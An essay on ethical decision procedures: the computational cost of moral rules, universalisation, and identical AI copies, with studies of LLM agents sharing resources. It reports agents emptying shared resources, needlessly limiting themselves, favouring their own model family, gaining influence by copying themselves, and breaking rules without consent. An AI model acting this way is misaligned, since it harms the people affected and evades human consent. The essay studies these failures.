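In 1984, Peter Railton developed the idea of a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to lead a life that does as much good as possible but doesn't try to calculate the good for every decision. Someone who always calculated the value of spending time with a friend would probably be a worse friend. Similarly, a nurse may do the most good by following a triage protocol.

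The critics might appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", and argue that an agent cannot be obliged to perform the best act if it cannot find it. But "can" could mean being able to perform the act or being able to identify it. Someone facing a safe with a million possible combinations can dial the right one, because dialling any of them is easy, but she cannot work out which one it is. Defenders of the distinction say that rightness requires only the ability to perform the act, while the critics want a theory that also takes into account the ability to identify it.

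A stronger reply is that someone has to choose the procedure. If the right procedure is the one that leads to the most welfare, finding it is another intractable problem. Bounded optimality faces the same difficulty.

The defender can answer that a procedure can be worth following even if it isn't the best one. Suppose twenty hospitals use one procedure and twenty use another. Weekly results per hospital have a standard deviation of 10 years of healthy life, and one procedure is better by an average of 2 years per week. A trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within twenty weeks, without anyone having to forecast the results. The criterion would still determine what the trial should measure.

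Such a trial misses effects that appear only later or only when everyone uses the same procedure. A procedure that draws on a shared reserve may work well when twenty hospitals use it but exhaust the reserve when forty do. Judging procedures by how well each individual user does is even riskier. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in which strategies written by language models spread by imitation. Its results suggest that copying whoever does best tends to lead large groups to poor collective outcomes.

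### Are rules cheaper?

Many people expect following rules to take less computation than weighing consequences. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel tested this in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* by analyzing how hard it is to check a given plan against different moral principles. In their model, a plan is a sequence of actions, and each action and each resulting fact has a number for how good or bad it is.

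| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear time |
| Do no harm | no harm in the result would disappear if the agent left out some of its actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | its actions are not bad, its goal is good, harm is not a means to the goal, and the result is good overall | co-NP-complete |
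| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid any harm in the result | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | no other plan leads to a better result | PSPACE-complete |

The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Naming the harm and the actions the agent should have left out is enough to show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm rule. Finding those actions can be hard because actions may cause harm in combination. Suppose a plan gives a patient two sedatives, either of which would make him fall. Leaving out one does not prevent the fall, but leaving out both does, so a checker has to consider sets of actions. A plan with thirty actions has more than a billion such sets.

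The deontological check is fast because somebody has already labelled every action as good, neutral or bad, so the checker only has to read the labels. The utilitarian check is slow because it compares the plan with every alternative. Adding up the value of the plan's own result is quick, and the double-effect principle includes this step. A consequentialist who asked only whether a plan does enough good could therefore check it quickly too.

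Checking a plan is also easier than finding one. Even if the rules permit every available action, the agent still has to find a plan that reaches its goal, which is PSPACE-complete in this model.

Reynolds, by contrast, found that applying rules and calculating consequences both take exponential time. The results probably differ because Lindner and colleagues count the steps needed to read labels on a finished plan, while Reynolds counts the histories that many agents' choices can produce. An agent can follow the rule "Never give a patient a double dose" by checking only the patient's chart, but to follow the rule "Never cause a shortage at another hospital", it must forecast what the other hospitals will do.

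Stenseke and Balkenius measured the running times of three programs over 300 decisions in ten simulated situations, each with several possible actions worth between −40 and 40 points. The first program tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time a situation came up. The second repeated any action that had turned out to have a positive value. It was much faster but reached lower values. The third explored like the first, then saved the best action in each situation as a rule. It reached the same values as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

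The saving came from not repeating a comparison. The first program could have saved about as much by remembering which action had scored highest, so the experiment shows the value of memory more than of rules. The saving also depends on the same situations recurring with the same values. A rule that the hospital system stored in a normal year could be wrong in an epidemic.

Stenseke and Balkenius propose a research field, moral tractability, to study which ethical problems an agent can solve with its resources. The moral tractability thesis applies this idea to people. If human moral thinking can carry out only tractable computations, a psychological theory in which people solve intractable problems in every case must be wrong. This limits which decision procedures people could be using, but it does not show that the acts they choose are right.

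### What if everyone did that?

Instead of predicting other people's choices, an agent can ask, "What if everyone did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this procedure universalisation and study it in threshold problems, where an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

In the main example, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Fewer than three people using the hook does no damage, but more than seven destroys the fishery. One man, John, wants to use it. The experimenters vary how many others would also like to, but make clear that none of them will. John's use is therefore harmless, and under a standard calculation of consequences it is permissible however many others are interested.

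Universalisation compares two imaginary worlds, one in which nobody uses the hook and one in which everyone who wants to use it does. The model gives the probability that a person will find the action acceptable as

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(n) is total welfare when all n interested people act, τ measures how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and β is any general leaning for or against. Suppose two users would gain 2 units between them, while ten would destroy the fishery and lose 10 units in total. With τ = 0.5 and β = 0, the probability is 73 per cent if two people are interested and less than 1 per cent if ten are.

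Levine and colleagues count only the people who would act if they felt free to, because imagining that everyone acts gives absurd results. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but this doesn't happen when everyone is free to become one, because most people don't want to.

In one study, 77 per cent of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why an act was wrong in a threshold problem, while only 20 per cent accepted the explanation that the act had harmed someone. But people do not reserve the first explanation for threshold problems, since 52 per cent of responses also accepted it for ordinary harms such as hitting a person. Children's and adults' judgements about particular cases also fitted the model.

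Universalisation saves a great deal of computation. Twenty people who each either use the hook or don't can produce 1,048,576 combinations of choices, but an agent that universalises considers only two. It also avoids the regress in which each person predicts what the others predict, because the agent doesn't need to predict what anyone will do.

### When everyone is a copy

Universalisation means asking "What if everyone did that?", which is usually a hypothetical question for people. Copies of an agent that receive the same input will in fact all do the same thing, so asking the question keeps them from wrongly judging an action as if only one of them were taking it.

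Universalising can still give a poor answer if the agent considers only definite actions. In the earlier example of forty hospitals and a region that can use 25 courses, every hospital would send one course, because all forty sending is better than none sending. Yet more good would be done if each hospital sent one with a probability of about 0.7. The agent therefore has to universalise over policies, including random ones, and searching for the best policy is again intractable.

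Random choice also works badly when copies must divide up a task. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two agents and eight targets this is 87.5 per cent. For forty hospitals and forty wards it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

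Predicting the other agents does not solve this problem. Yuan and colleagues had identical language-model agents collect coloured balls without communicating, and asked each to predict its teammate's choice. The predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate when both agents had to pick the same ball, but only about 30 per cent accurate when they had to pick different ones. An agent that simulates its copy repeats its own reasoning, so if it responds to the prediction by switching to another ball, the copy switches too.

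The method that worked gave each agent a public role, such as leader or follower. Each agent then used what all of them could see to work out how the whole team should divide the work. The success rate across all tasks rose from 71.1 to 99.6 per cent. In effect, each agent universalised a rule of the form "whoever has role 1 takes this target, and whoever has role 2 takes that one".

When agents are only similar, it is unclear who counts as "everyone". If Poof will not push his button, Whiff achieves nothing by asking what would happen if both did, so Regan's procedure begins by identifying the willing cooperators. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people accepted them, have to decide what share of people to assume would accept them. Brad Hooker chose 90 per cent. At 100 per cent there would be no offenders, so the ideal rules would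 give no useful guidance on deterring them. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* quotes critics who find the figure of 90 per cent arbitrary. One alternative is to average a rule's value over every level of acceptance, which requires even more calculation.

The paper proposes that an agent instead evaluate its own act, but count as consequences everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, including what similar agents do. A voter who knows that thousands of people reason as she does would then count all their votes. This resembles Dai's approach to copies, and it makes who counts as "everyone" a question of fact. That question may be hard to answer, though, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

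### Language models sharing a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested universalisation on AI agents in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents, all running the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock, or 120 tons each over a year.

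Most of the fifteen models did badly. Groups running the weakest ones emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units. Groups running the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, but only 33 per cent when one selfish newcomer joined.

The researchers then told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. This is good evidence that the sentence helps, but not that universalising is the reason, because the sentence also gives agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have to calculate. Models that were better at calculating this amount in separate tests also sustained the resource for longer.

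Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment with three runs per condition. Large models sustained the fishery with or without the sentence, and small ones failed without it. In groups that mixed two models, the stronger one could lead the weaker one to behave more sustainably.

Newer models still have this problem. In one game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the most efficient of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 62 per cent efficiency, and groups running Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted fewer than three rounds on average. More reasoning does not reliably help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning models contributed less to a shared fund than other models did, which left both the group and the individual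 agents worse off.

Models can also cooperate when it does no good. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players pay into a common pool, and if the pool misses its target, all of them lose their savings with probability p. Suppose six players have 40 units each and the target is 120. If each pays an equal share, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is better whenever p is below 1/2. Yet most models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk, including zero.

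Universalisation would have given the right answer here, because when there is no risk, nothing bad happens if nobody pays. The models seem to have used a simpler rule, "pay your share", without comparing what happens if everyone pays with what happens if nobody does. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a similar error, though only as suggestive evidence, because its simulation was not designed to test cooperation. Agents running Claude limited what they took to preserve a shared resource and went bankrupt, although individual and collective interests did not conflict in the simulation. They followed the story in their instructions instead of the payoffs.

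### Approximating an agreement

Universalisation can also serve as a rough way to find rules that everyone could accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of several tools. Contractualism holds that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. An agent can rarely work out those terms exactly, so the paper proposes approximating them, with more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

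The most demanding method is to have the people affected negotiate. A cheaper one is to simulate their negotiation, and a cheaper one still is to ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. The cheapest is to apply a rule that earlier agreements have already produced. The agent should choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with no agreement, and C measures the resources the method uses. The product of gains comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and favours equal gains more than a sum does. If two patients could gain either 6 years each or 13 and 1, the products are 36 and 13, while the sums are 12 and 14. An agent that followed this formula perfectly would therefore sometimes reject the option with the most total welfare. Levine and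 colleagues note that a utilitarian could use the same approximation strategy with a different goal.

The formula has two problems in the hospital example. With ten courses for thirty patients, at least twenty patients gain nothing, so every allocation has a product of zero. The formula can compare allocations only if a patient's chance in a lottery counts as a gain. The second problem is that the units affect how much the cost term matters. If the agent measures forty people's gains in half-years instead of years, the product becomes about a trillion times larger, while the cost at most doubles. The agent would then almost always choose the method with the largest cost term.

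An experiment tested the idea without using the formula. The researchers wrote 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach them. Following the usual rule was right in half the cases, while in the rest breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual and important the case was wrote an amount in between and still tended to be accurate.

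The near-perfect score for simulated negotiation is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same kind of reasoning to decide which answers were correct. An agent that chooses its method by the stakes must also recognise high stakes with little computation, which may be hard in the first week of an epidemic.

Copies of an agent make it harder to decide who counts as a party to the agreement. Copies that share one welfare function have nothing to bargain over with each other. But if each counted as a party with its own interests, an agent could gain influence by copying itself. Under the product rule, one system and one person would get 50 units each out of 100, but four copies and one person would get 20 each, giving the copies 80 in total.

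Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models would help or comfort other AI agents, for instance by giving up places in a queue for computing time. Across all the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. If such a model simulated a negotiation, it might give too much weight to the interests of models in its own family.

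Copies can also underestimate the stakes and the consent they need. Suppose a depot holds forty courses of the drug in reserve, and nobody can reach its manager. Each of forty installations has one dying patient, simulates the manager's answer, and correctly concludes that he would lend one course to save a life. Together they empty the depot, which he would never have agreed to. To avoid this, each installation would have to simulate whether he would let all forty hospitals borrow a course whenever they have a dying patient.
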